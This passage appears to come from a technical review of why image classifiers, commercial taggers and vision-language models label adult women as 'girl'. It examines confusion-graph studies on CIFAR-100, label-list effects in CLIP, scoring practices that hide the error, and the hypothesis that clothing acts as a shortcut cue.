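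During training, a network receives a penalty for each picture, called the loss, and the training program adjusts the network to make the loss smaller. Peterson and colleagues used a common form of loss called cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ p(c) · ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of annotators who chose class c, q(c) is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. With a hard label, p is 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others. The following table compares two invented networks on the picture above:

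| | "Woman" | "Girl" | "Man" | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.37 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Training with the hard label favours network A, which gives "woman" a probability close to 1, while training with the soft label favours network B, whose probabilities match the split among the annotators. Both networks still output "woman", so soft labels won't necessarily change how many women a network labels as girls. But they can make the network's uncertainty visible, so that a program could, for example, pass the picture to a person or answer "female, age unclear".

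Peterson and colleagues tested soft labels by training eight types of network on CIFAR-10H. Compared with hard labels for the same pictures, soft labels raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered the loss from 0.7 to 0.5. Accuracy was low for CIFAR-10 because the networks were trained on only about 9,000 pictures. On less similar pictures, such as zebras labelled as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. Their second-ranked label also matched people's second choice more often.

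CIFAR-10 has no classes for people, so this experiment didn't test soft labels for "woman" and "girl". A test could use CIFAR-100, which has 2,500 training pictures of people. Collecting 50 labels for each picture would cost only about $940 at the rate Peterson and colleagues paid.

But soft labels show uncertainty only when annotators disagree. One of the COCO photographs in Bhargava's thesis shows a blurred motorcyclist whose gender nobody could determine. Three caption writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person". A soft label for gender based on these captions would be 100% male, because every writer who mentioned a gender assumed the rider was a man. Similarly, if every annotator calls women of about 20 "girls", the soft label will be 100% "girl", the same as the hard label.

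Shared habits are also harder for a network to overcome than individual mistakes. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10N with thirteen methods. The human labels were right about 82% of the time, and the networks 84.5% to 90% of the time. The networks could do better because people often made different mistakes, which partly cancel out over thousands of pictures. If most annotators use "girl" for young women, their errors don't cancel out, and the network learns the same usage. Adding more annotators would help only if they used the word differently.

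## Which people classes neural networks confuse in CIFAR-100

Fröhlich and colleagues studied the errors of two networks they had trained on CIFAR-100. Their method, GRAPHIC, turns a confusion matrix into a map of the classes a network mixes up. The first network, ResNet-50, is a widely used convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. The second, which they call EffVit, is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another.

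### How GRAPHIC works

A neural network processes a picture in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs a score for every class. An ordinary confusion matrix covers only the network's final answers. GRAPHIC also produces confusion matrices for the hidden layers before the last one, so researchers can see at what stage a network begins to tell two classes apart.

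Hidden layers don't output answers, so Fröhlich and colleagues add a small program that does. This is a linear classifier, which computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant:

z = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W contains the weights and b the constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A linear classifier is too simple to do much of the recognition itself, so its predictions mostly reflect what the layer has already computed.

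The linear classifier learns by reducing this loss:

L = λ · CE(z, y) + (1 − λ) · CE(z, ỹ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, y is the ground-truth label, and ỹ is the label that the full network gives the picture. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each label counts. With λ = 1, the linear classifier learns the ground-truth labels, and its accuracy shows how well the layer separates the classes. With λ = 0, it learns to imitate the network, including its mistakes, so if the network labels a woman "girl", the linear classifier is trained to do the same. Fröhlich and colleagues use λ = 0 to study confusions because they are interested in the network's own predictions, not what a better classifier could do with the same activations.

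They trained the linear classifiers on 80% of the training pictures. They then calculated one set of confusion matrices from the other 20% and another from the 100 pictures per class that neither the network nor the linear classifiers had seen.

The next step deletes the correct answers on the diagonal of the confusion matrix C:

A = C − C ⊙ I

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry. Only the errors remain in A, and they can be drawn as a directed graph in which each class is a point. The arrow from class i to class j has the weight A(i, j), the share of pictures from class i that the classifier labels as j. The woman-to-girl and girl-to-woman error rates are therefore the weights of two separate arrows. A class's out-degree is the sum of the weights on the arrows leaving it, which is its total error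 rate. Its in-degree is the sum of the weights on the arrows arriving at it, which measures how often the classifier gives that label to pictures from other classes.

Finally, an algorithm sorts the classes into groups that have many errors inside them and few between them. It looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, Q:

Q = (1/t) Σ [ A(i, j) − out(i) · in(j) / t ]

The sum runs over all pairs of classes in the same group, and t is the total weight of all arrows. The second term in the brackets is the weight an arrow would have if the errors on class i were spread over the other classes in proportion to how often each is given as a wrong answer. Researchers usually take a modularity above 0.3 as evidence of real groups.

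ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 70.26%, so its 100 error rates add up to t = 100 × 0.2974 = 29.74. If "woman" has an out-degree of 0.30 and "girl" an in-degree of 0.40, the expected weight of the arrow from "woman" to "girl" is 0.30 × 0.40 / 29.74, or about 0.4%. If the actual rate is 15%, nearly forty times as high, putting the two classes in the same group raises Q considerably.

The groups don't show the direction of the errors, because reversing every arrow in the graph would leave Q unchanged. Comparing the two arrows between women and girls shows whether a network labels more women as girls or more girls as women.

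### The people classes form one group

After a single pass through the training pictures, ResNet-50 classified only 3.14% of pictures correctly and used the labels "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum" far too often. The overused labels depended partly on chance, since "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum" when Fröhlich and colleagues changed the order of the training pictures. After 26 passes, accuracy was 54.95% and the classes for people already formed a recognisable group, as did those for trees and animals. When training ended after 71 passes, baby, boy, girl, man and woman were in one group with strong arrows between them.

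One of the 20 official groups in CIFAR-100 is also "people". But the networks never saw these groups during training, and the groups GRAPHIC finds generally differ from them. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked at the official groups directly in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, using a smaller relative of ResNet-50. When their network misclassified a person, it usually chose another people class and almost never a reptile.

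In one of ResNet-50's earlier layers, "flatfish" also belonged to the people group, because of the anglers in the flatfish pictures. The network labelled flatfish as men, but not men as flatfish. A plausible reason is that many pictures of flatfish contain a man, while few pictures of men contain a flatfish. Errors can therefore be very lopsided because of what the pictures contain, even if the network doesn't treat either class as more important or more typical.

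Fröhlich and colleagues also ranked the classes by out-degree to see which ones the fully trained networks found hardest:

| | ResNet-50 | EffVit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest, starting with the most errors | otter, man, lizard, seal, girl | boy, bowl, girl, otter, pine tree |
| Easiest, starting with the fewest errors | wardrobe, motorcycle, road, sunflower, mountain | motorcycle, orange, sunflower, pickup truck, road |

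"Girl" and "otter" are the only classes among the hardest five for both networks. ResNet-50's hardest five also include "man", and EffVit's include "boy", but "woman" is in neither list. Both networks therefore made at least as many errors on girls as on women. The lists don't show how often the networks mistook girls for women, since many of the errors on girls may have been "boy" or "baby".

The overlap between the two lists fits a broader result from Benz and colleagues. For several types of network, they calculated how far the accuracy on each class was above or below the network's average. They compared these patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and around 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100, it was above 0.83 for every pair of networks. They conclude that the difficulty of a class comes from the dataset, not from the design of the network, and suggest that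 a class is hard when another class looks very similar. All classes had the same number of training pictures, so a shortage of examples can't explain why some were harder than others.

### Errors between women and girls

The network mislabelled women as girls and girls as women, but Fröhlich and colleagues don't say which error was more common, so the sign of its directional asymmetry is unknown. The human participants labelled far fewer women as girls than girls as women, so their asymmetry was clearly negative.

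The following invented rates, in percent, show how much this leaves open:

| | Woman-to-girl rate | Girl-to-woman rate | Directional asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 14 | −10 |
| Network 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Network 3 | 18 | 12 | +6 |

All three networks fit the description, since each labels women as girls much more often than the participants do. But only network 3 labels women as girls more often than it labels girls as women, so the finding does not show that networks generally make the first error more often than the second.

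Equal rates would be normal for a network. Benz and colleagues found that the errors in CIFAR-10 were nearly symmetric. If a network often labelled cats as dogs, it labelled dogs as cats about as often. If the same holds for women and girls, the human error pattern is the unusual one, and we need to explain why people so rarely call a woman a girl.

The actual rates would settle the question, but Fröhlich and colleagues published them only as two graphs, one of the participants' errors and one of the network's. Each graph has arrows between the five class names but no numbers. The project's code and full-resolution graphics are public, so other researchers could try to recover the rates or rerun the analysis. They would first have to establish which network was compared with the participants, because the paper calls it only "the NN". It is probably ResNet-50, the network in the neighbouring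 examples. If so, the comparison doesn't show whether EffVit makes the same errors.

The participants also chose between only five labels, while the network chose between 100. This gave the network more ways to be wrong, which may be one reason the participants' error rates were generally lower. The extra labels are unlikely to explain the woman-to-girl errors, though, since they would, if anything, draw some of those errors away to other classes. A fairer comparison would take the highest of the network's scores for the five people classes as its answer.

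Another difference, which is harder to remove, is that the network learned "girl" from the CIFAR-100 labels, where the word may include young adults, while the participants relied on their own sense of its meaning.

### An error rate for the pair

Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, do give a number for women and girls. They trained ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50, to an accuracy of 69.98% on CIFAR-100 and searched for the two classes it confused most. Out of 4,950 possible pairs, these were "girl" and "woman". Their measure of confusion is the average of the two error rates:

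confusion = ½ · (woman-to-girl rate + girl-to-woman rate)

The network confused women and girls in 15.5% of test pictures, or 31 of 200, with 100 pictures per class. On average, a network with the same accuracy labels one particular class as another only 0.3% of the time. The paper includes examples in both directions, but the 15.5% average doesn't show how the errors were split. The network could have labelled 16 women as girls and 15 girls as women, or 25 women as girls and only 6 girls as women.

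Other researchers who draw graphs of network errors also combine the two directions. *Confusion Graph* (Jin, Dou and colleagues, 2017), the closest forerunner of GRAPHIC, uses the network's top five scores for each picture. If the second-highest score for a picture of a woman belongs to "girl", the method adds that score, rescaled, to a line between the two classes. A picture of a girl with a high score for "woman" adds to the same line. The graph captures near misses as well as errors, which is useful for finding classes that look alike, but it doesn't show which class the network mistook for which. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) starts from a confusion matrix with a separate rate for each direction, then averages the two rates to make the matrix symmetric.

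Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion, and their results suggest that it is hard to reduce. Ordinary further training brought the confusion to 14.3% on average. Giving the two classes extra weight during this training didn't help, and the confusion was 15.2%. The largest reduction, to 10.5%, came from multiplying the network's outputs for both "girl" and "woman" by a small constant before choosing the highest output.

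That last method reduces woman-to-girl errors without making the network better at telling women from girls. It shrinks the "woman" and "girl" scores by the same factor, so if "girl" scores higher for a picture of a woman, it still does afterwards. The picture stops counting as a woman-to-girl error only if a third label, such as "man" or "boy", now scores highest, and that label is also wrong. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 69.98% to 69.76%.

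Extra weight may have failed because many of the pictures fit both labels, and giving an ambiguous picture more weight doesn't make it less ambiguous. But the network may also have been unable to learn the difference, even where people can see it, because it was small and trained on only 500 thumbnails of women.

### What 100 pictures per class can show

With only 100 test pictures per class, these rates are all imprecise. If a measured rate is 15%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 22%, and the difference between two such rates is even less certain. An 18 to 13 split of the 31 errors that Zhong and colleagues found would be no evidence of an asymmetry. The split would have to be about 21 to 10 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

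Smaller asymmetries take more pictures to detect. Suppose a network really labels 15% of women as girls and 10% of girls as women. Researchers would need to test it on nearly 700 pictures of each class to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. CIFAR-100 contains only 600 of each, including the training pictures. Researchers could get close to the required number by training six networks, each with a different sixth of the pictures left out, and testing each network on the pictures it hadn't seen. This would reduce the standard error of the difference from about 5 percentage points to about 2.

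The human rates are no more precise. The participants labelled roughly 330 different pictures, or about 66 per class if these were spread evenly. Having 31 people label each picture makes the answer for that picture more reliable, but it doesn't add pictures of women or girls to the sample. With the invented rates of 4% and 14%, the standard error of the participants' asymmetry could be as high as 5 points. The difference between their asymmetry and network 1's would then be 10 points, with a standard error of about 7.

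A difference of that size could be chance. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, for two reasons. Participants often disagreed about a picture, so the average depends less on a few pictures, and they and the network labelled many of the same pictures. Fröhlich and colleagues don't report a significance test. A suitable test would check, picture by picture, whether the network answered "girl" for women whom most participants had labelled "woman".

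Networks of the same type will also make somewhat different mistakes if they are trained from different random starting values. Fröhlich and colleagues trained their linear classifiers five times, with different starting values each time, and found that the strength of the groups barely changed. But all five runs used activations from the same trained network, so this doesn't show how much the errors would vary between networks.

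Over five rounds of further training, Zhong and colleagues found an average confusion between "girl" and "woman" of 14.3%, give or take 1.8 points. The difference between the rate of women labelled as girls and the rate of girls labelled as women could vary more than this. If a network's boundary between the two classes moves a little towards the women, it labels more women as girls and fewer girls as women, while the average of the two rates hardly changes. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar swing under one of their methods, where the network labelled many dogs as cats at one point in training and many cats as dogs at another. The direction of the asymmetry might therefore reverse from one trained network to the next.

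Even a precise result for ResNet-50 and EffVit would apply only to a narrow case, because both networks learned to recognize people from just 2,500 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Many current classifiers are pretrained, meaning they learn from a much larger collection of pictures before they are trained on the dataset in question. Such a network might separate women from girls better, or it might apply the label "girl" the way its earlier training data did.

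Fröhlich and colleagues also tested EffVit on Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes include bikinis and miniskirts but not women or girls. Filus and colleagues examined CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabeled pictures. They describe CIFAR-100 as one of their datasets but report results only for mini-ImageNet, and those results don't cover errors between women and girls.

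## Adult women labelled as girls by image taggers and vision-language models

Commercial image taggers, which Google, Amazon and other companies sell as online services, have also labelled adult women as girls. They work on full-size photographs, unlike the networks in the previous section, which learned to recognise people from a few thousand thumbnails. A tagger can return several labels per picture, so "girl" may appear alongside "woman".

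### Portraits of members of Congress

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) ran two sets of photographs through Google Cloud Vision. The first contained the official portraits of the members of the 115th US Congress, all in business dress and mostly sitting in front of a plain background. The second contained 198,170 pictures that these members posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018. At least three paid workers noted whether they saw men, women or children in each of 9,250 Twitter pictures.

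One part of the service detected people and reported whether they were men or women. It missed more women than men:

| Share detected | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Official portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Twitter pictures | 25.8% | 45.3% |

These misses show how often the service failed to report a woman. They don't show what it reported instead, if anything, so they cannot be counted as woman-to-girl errors.

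The descriptive labels, which came from another part of the service, are more relevant. Google labelled congresswomen "girl" significantly more often than congressmen. Schwemmer and colleagues show the exact share only in a chart, but according to Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like ‘Daddy Knows Best’*, "girl" was among the ten most frequent labels on the chart's list for women, and "boy" was not on the list for men. *Gender bias in image labeling systems*, a blog post by Lockhart (2020), one of the researchers, adds that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services each labelled some congresswomen "girl" and no congressman "boy".

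All three services therefore applied child labels to women and men at different rates. It is unknown whether they label women as girls more often than they label girls as women, because there are no girls in Congress.

The youngest man and woman in the portraits were both 34, so borderline ages can't explain these labels. Loose use of "girl" for adult women might explain them, since it would affect only women's labels. But Amazon's service also labelled congresswomen "teen", "kid" and "child", and English speakers don't normally call a woman of 34 or older a kid. Either the service associated some of these women with children, or it added "kid" automatically whenever it returned "girl". Microsoft's labels are weaker evidence, because in portraits of women, its service also detected cakes and kitchens that weren't there.

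The Twitter pictures show how such labels can mislead researchers. Google labelled about 5% of the pictures posted by congresswomen "girl", compared with 1.5% of those posted by congressmen. Most of this difference could come from Google labelling the congresswomen themselves "girl", rather than from congresswomen posting more pictures of girls. Suppose that a third of all the pictures show the politician who posted them, and that Google labels 10% of the congresswomen in these pictures "girl" and none of the congressmen. That alone would produce a difference of 3.3 percentage points, almost as large as the real one. Similarly, Lockhart points out that Democrats posted more pictures labelled as showing girls and children than Republicans did, but that this may only reflect the larger number of women among the Democrats.

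These results describe services from before 2020, and nobody can repeat the test on Google's current service. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020) reports that Google told developers in February 2020 that it would stop labelling people by gender. In VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a spokesperson explained that the service would return a neutral label such as "person", because appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. This removes the word "girl" from the output but doesn't improve the model's judgement of age. A model that mistakes a woman for a child could still return a neutral label for children.

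### Adults with Down syndrome

Services can also mistake adults for children without using the word "girl". In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon Rekognition and a service from Clarifai on 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it, with each group half male and half female. Both services labelled people with Down syndrome "child" more often than people without it, although the two groups contained similar numbers of children.

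The services also estimated ages, and the researchers knew the real age of 130 of the people with Down syndrome. These adults were younger on average than those in the comparison group, so it is fairer to compare people of the same age. The following shares come from the counts that Rondina and colleagues published:

| Adults whom the service placed in an age range below 20 | With Down syndrome | Without |
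|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, real age 20–29 | 17 of 51 (33%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Clarifai, real age 30–39 | 4 of 22 (18%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Amazon, real age 20–29 | 15 of 51 (29%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Amazon, real age 30–39 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |

Most of the misplaced adults ended up in the 10–19 range, which includes ages 18 and 19, so the services did not necessarily classify all of them as minors. The numbers are also small. Chance could explain the difference for Amazon among people in their twenties, but the difference for Clarifai is too large for that. Rondina and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their models on too few pictures of people with Down syndrome.

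The study does not show whether women with Down syndrome were more likely than men to be taken for children, because its counts combine the two. It does report that errors in recognising gender differed between males and females. Both services recognised 85% of the males with Down syndrome as male, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of the other males. Every male with Down syndrome whom they labelled female was a child or an adolescent.

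### How scoring can hide the error

Many studies of gender bias would not notice a woman labelled "girl", because they merge "woman" with "girl" and "man" with "boy" before they count errors. Here are four invented photographs:

| Person in the photograph | Classifier's answer | Scored on all four labels | Scored after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 36 | woman | correct | correct |
| Woman of 41 | girl | wrong | correct |
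| Man of 38 | man | correct | correct |
| Man of 45 | man | correct | correct |

With all four labels, the classifier correctly classifies half of the women and all of the men. With merged labels, it correctly classifies all of the women as well.

Mahadev and Chakravarti (2021), in *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models*, tested a classifier trained on Open Images on photographs of 41 women and 33 men, most of them in their twenties. They compared its confidence in "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", then merged the four labels into "male" and "female". The classifier classified 23 of the women as male and none of the men as female. The other 18 women count as correct whether "woman" or "girl" scored higher, so the share of women labelled as girls could be anything from 0% to 44%.

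Studies can merge women and girls at different stages. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) sorts captions with a list of female words that includes "woman", "girl", "wife" and "daughter", so a caption that calls a grown woman a girl counts as female. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), Hall, Gustafson and colleagues measure how well models recognise objects, such as neckties, next to people of each gender. They merge the classes when they decide which photographs show women, so their results for "women" include pictures of girls.

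Researchers who need merged scores could also publish the four-label confusion matrix, since both come from the same answers. They could also label gender and age separately, as Schumann and colleagues did, as long as they report the age errors for each gender.

Scoring that tolerates small age errors can also hide this mistake. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) counts an age estimate as correct if it is within five years of the real age. An estimate of 16 for a 20-year-old woman therefore counts as correct, even though it mistakes an adult for a minor.

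### Choosing from a written list

The classifiers in the earlier sections have a fixed set of classes, while a vision-language model, which learns from pictures and text together, can work with any labels a user writes. An early and widely used example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. During training, OpenAI adjusted both networks so that a picture and its own caption would produce similar lists. As Hall and colleagues explain, CLIP compares a picture with a label by calculating their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. To choose among several labels, it computes the similarity s for each and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

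p(k) = exp(100 · s(k)) / Σ exp(100 · s(j))

The sum runs over every label on the list. The factor of 100, which the released CLIP models use, turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability.

Suppose a photograph of a woman of 22 has a similarity of 0.268 with "girl", 0.262 with "woman", 0.250 with "child" and 0.215 with "man". These numbers are invented, but they show how much the list matters:

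| Labels on the list | "Woman" | "Man" | Third label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman, man | 99% | 1% | – | woman |
| woman, man, child | 76% | 1% | 23% | woman |
| woman, man, girl | 35% | 0.3% | 64% | girl |

Every row uses the same picture and model, so the similarity between the picture and "woman" is also the same, and only the other labels on the list change. Adding a label can move a picture to that new label, but not from one old label to another, because the picture's similarities to the old labels stay the same. If the list doesn't include "girl", the woman-to-girl rate is exactly zero, however poorly the model tells women from girls.

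In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of adding a label to the list CLIP chooses from, using 10,000 photographs of faces. Their first list contained 14 labels that combined race and gender, along with offensive ones such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP gave one of the offensive labels to 29.5% of the people aged 10 to 19. Adding "child" to the list reduced this share to 14.7%. They call the choice of labels "class design" and conclude that it can strongly affect a model's accuracy and biases.

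The experiment also gives indirect evidence that CLIP labelled some adults as children. When the label "child" was added, the share of people aged 30 to 39 given an offensive label fell from 13.9% to 13.4%. Adding a label cannot move pictures between the existing labels, so that half a percentage point must have been relabelled "child". The full share of adults labelled "child" was probably higher, because some may previously have been given race and gender labels. Agarwal and colleagues do not report that share, or how it differed between women and men.

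The wording of a label also matters, because CLIP learned the word "girl" from captions, and people often use it for young women. A user searching for children might get fewer adults with a label such as "a girl under ten", although none of these studies tested this.

When a model can return several labels, its output also depends on the threshold a label has to reach. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Congress test with CLIP, using the combined labels that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned. "Executive" was a label for men at a threshold of 4%, but for both men and women at 0.5%. Similarly, a low threshold could add "girl" to many portraits for which "woman" is the model's first choice. Agarwal and colleagues discuss CLIP's labels for hair, clothing and occupations, but not whether it labelled congresswomen "girl".

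### Tests of current models

Newer vision-language models answer questions in ordinary sentences, and the wording of the question, rather than a list of labels, determines which answers are possible. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) asks four such models two kinds of question. One asks what the person in a picture is doing, so the model can answer with "woman", "girl" or "person". The other asks the model to guess whether the person is male or female, which rules out "girl" as an answer. The study uses generated pictures of faceless figures at work, so it can't show whether the models mistake women for girls, but a study of that error could use the same two kinds of question.

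There seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 that measures, separately for women and men, how often current models mistake adults for minors. Nor does there seem to be one that measures how often they label women as girls. Several recent studies come close:

| Study | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *HumaniBench* (2025) | Accuracy on questions about age and about gender | Age errors for each gender |
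| *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* | Age and gender accuracy on photographs of adults | Children, and age errors for each gender |
| *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) | Error rates for males and females | Errors about age |
| Kireev and colleagues | Detection of pictures that show a minor | The gender of the people in the pictures |

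Separate accuracy figures for gender and age don't show how often models label women as girls. The 2026 study of omnimodal models, which handle sound and video as well as pictures, found that four models identified gender correctly in 95% to 99% of photographs, but their age estimates for people aged 18 to 29 were within five years only 55% to 74% of the time. The remaining estimates could be too low for women and too high for men, or equally wrong for both. *HumaniBench* has the same limitation, and the strongest models it tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current. Other studies, such as *VLAgeBench* (2026), ask models for an age in years, which is a different task from choosing between "woman" and "girl".

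Kireev and colleagues come closest to testing the boundary between adults and minors. They used Amazon Rekognition, which estimates an age range for every face, and counted a picture as showing a child if any range began below 18. This rule correctly flagged 64.1% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. Using the middle of each range instead lowered these figures to 61.0% and 2.5%.

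The false alarms would be a good place to look for a gender gap. The dataset has 8,262 pictures without a child, so the first rule wrongly flagged about 420 of them. Annotators could record the perceived gender of each person whose face triggered an alarm and of the adults whom the service judged correctly. If the service flagged a larger share of the women than of the men, its age estimates would show a gender gap. The word "girl" could not be the direct cause, because the service estimates age in years.

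## Whether revealing clothing in training images causes the errors

The clothing explanation comes from two sentences in an appendix, where Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to recognise women mainly by their bikinis and then label fully clothed women as girls. They offer this only as one possible reason for the errors. They don't report how many CIFAR-100 pictures of women show bikinis or what the mislabelled women were wearing.

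If they are right, the bikini is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but isn't part of what the label means. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes a well-known shortcut in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond hair is strongly associated with women in these photographs, so a network that learns gender from them uses hair colour as a clue.

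### Why a missing bikini matters

Bikinis in training images could affect how a network labels women who aren't wearing one. If a feature is evidence for "woman", its absence is evidence against "woman", and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

Suppose a network knows two things about each picture. One is a maturity cue, x, a number that sums up how grown-up the person looks. The other is the clothing, c, which is either swimwear or other clothes. The odds that the picture belongs to "woman" and not "girl" are then:

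P(woman | x, c) / P(girl | x, c) = [ P(woman) / P(girl) ] · [ p(x | woman) / p(x | girl) ] · [ P(c | woman) / P(c | girl) ]

This version of the rule assumes that, within each class, clothing is unrelated to how mature people look. The network outputs "woman" if the odds are above 1.

The following numbers are invented. The two classes are equally large, so the first factor is 1. The maturity cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and its mean is 0 for girls and 1.5 for women. Swimwear appears in 40% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of girls. Writing r for the last factor and taking logarithms, the network answers "woman" if

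1.5x − 1.125 + ln r > 0, or x > 0.75 − (ln r) / 1.5

A network that does not use clothing has r = 1, so its boundary is at 0.75, halfway between the two means. It labels 22.7% of women as girls and the same percentage of girls as women.

For a network that uses clothing, r is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 when the person wears swimwear, which lowers the boundary to −0.64. For other clothes, r is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63, which raises the boundary to 1.06, so a woman wearing them has to look more mature than before to be labelled "woman". The network labels 32.9% of women in other clothes as girls, but only 1.6% of women in swimwear. Overall, it labels 0.6 × 32.9% + 0.4 × 1.6% = 20.4% of women as girls.

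| Error rates in percent | Woman-to-girl | Girl-to-woman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores clothing | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Network uses clothing, all pictures | 20.4 | 17.5 | 18.9 |
| Network uses clothing, no swimwear | 32.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 |

The shortcut reduces the network's errors on pictures like those it was trained on, so training favours it and a test on similar pictures won't reveal a problem. On pictures without swimwear, such as office portraits, the shortcut raises the average error by only one percentage point, but the error rates in the two directions now differ by about 18 points. Accuracy alone would hardly show the change.

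The review *Human Gender Classification* (2015) reports that one method that took hairstyle and clothing into account lowered the error rate in recognising gender by 25.1%, compared with methods that used only the face.

### What the shortcut would have to do in CIFAR-100

The example also shows a problem with the clothing explanation. Fröhlich and colleagues compared the network with people on CIFAR-100 pictures, which presumably contain about as much swimwear as the training pictures. The second row of the table therefore applies, and in that row the shortcut lowers the woman-to-girl rate from 22.7% to 20.4%, so a network that gave clothing the right weight would label fewer women as girls than one that ignored it.

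The hypothesis explains the errors better if the network relies too much on clothing. If it gave clothing twice the proper weight, by doubling ln r, it would label 26.7% of women as girls and 13.1% of girls as women. Its average error would be 19.9%, still lower than if it ignored clothing. Such overreliance is plausible because a misleading feature can be easier to learn than the one that matters, as Sarridis and colleagues point out.

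Clothing also matters more when the picture shows little else. Here are the error rates for clothed people when the means of the maturity cue are closer together or further apart, again for a network that gives clothing the right weight:

| Distance between the means | Woman-to-girl | Girl-to-woman | Directional asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9% | 4.9% | +4 |
| 1.5 | 32.9% | 14.5% | +18 |
| 0.75 | 59.4% | 16.2% | +43 |

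In a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail, a face may be only a few pixels wide, so a network may have little information besides clothing and background. People see the same pixels, but they have seen women in all kinds of clothes and can probably tell more about age from a blurred face. These advantages alone would give people lower error rates, whether or not the training images included bikinis.

"Other clothes" is also a broad category, since a blazer suggests an adult much more strongly than a T-shirt does. If 20% of the women and 1% of the girls wear office clothes, and the swimwear figures stay the same, then 40% of the women and 94% of the girls wear everyday clothes. The network would then label 0.3% of the women in office clothes as girls, but 42.8% of those in everyday clothes.

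Commercial image taggers labelled some congresswomen "girl" in their official portraits, although business dress should protect against this error if revealing clothing causes it. The clothing explanation could still hold if the taggers had learned to use bikinis but not blazers as cues, which seems unlikely for services trained to recognise clothing. The portraits are weak evidence about CIFAR-100 networks, which learned from far fewer pictures.

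The mechanism also applies to men. A beard is strong evidence of "man", so its absence should push clean-shaven men towards "boy". The bikini hypothesis therefore doesn't by itself explain why a classifier would label women as children more often than it does men. The features that distinguish women would also have to cause more errors than those that distinguish men.

### The recoloured trees

Fröhlich and colleagues did test a different shortcut in the same paper. Their network often labelled maples as oaks, and less often oaks as maples. Many maples in the pictures had red or yellow autumn leaves, while most oaks were green. They suspected the network used leaf colour to tell the two apart, so they recoloured five pictures of maples and five of oaks in an image editor and ran them through the network again.

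| Pictures | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 maples | autumn colours to green | "maple" became "oak" twice and "willow" once |
| 2 maples | green to autumn colours | "oak" became "maple" once; the other was already "maple", and its probability rose from 14.6% to 15.7% |
| 5 oaks | green to autumn colours | "oak" became "maple" twice; the other three stayed "oak", but the probability of "maple" rose |

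The network's answer changed for six of the ten pictures, and its output for the other four moved in the expected direction. Ten hand-picked pictures can't show how many of the errors leaf colour causes, and without a control edit, such as recolouring the sky, the editing itself could have caused the changes. But because the experiment changed the leaf colour and left the tree's shape alone, it is much better evidence than a list of mislabelled maples.

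Maples in CIFAR-100 typically have autumn leaves, and the network tends to label green ones as oaks. If bikinis work the same way for images of women, the network would tend to label women in other clothing as girls. Nobody has run the corresponding experiment on clothing, so the tree results only make the clothing hypothesis more plausible.

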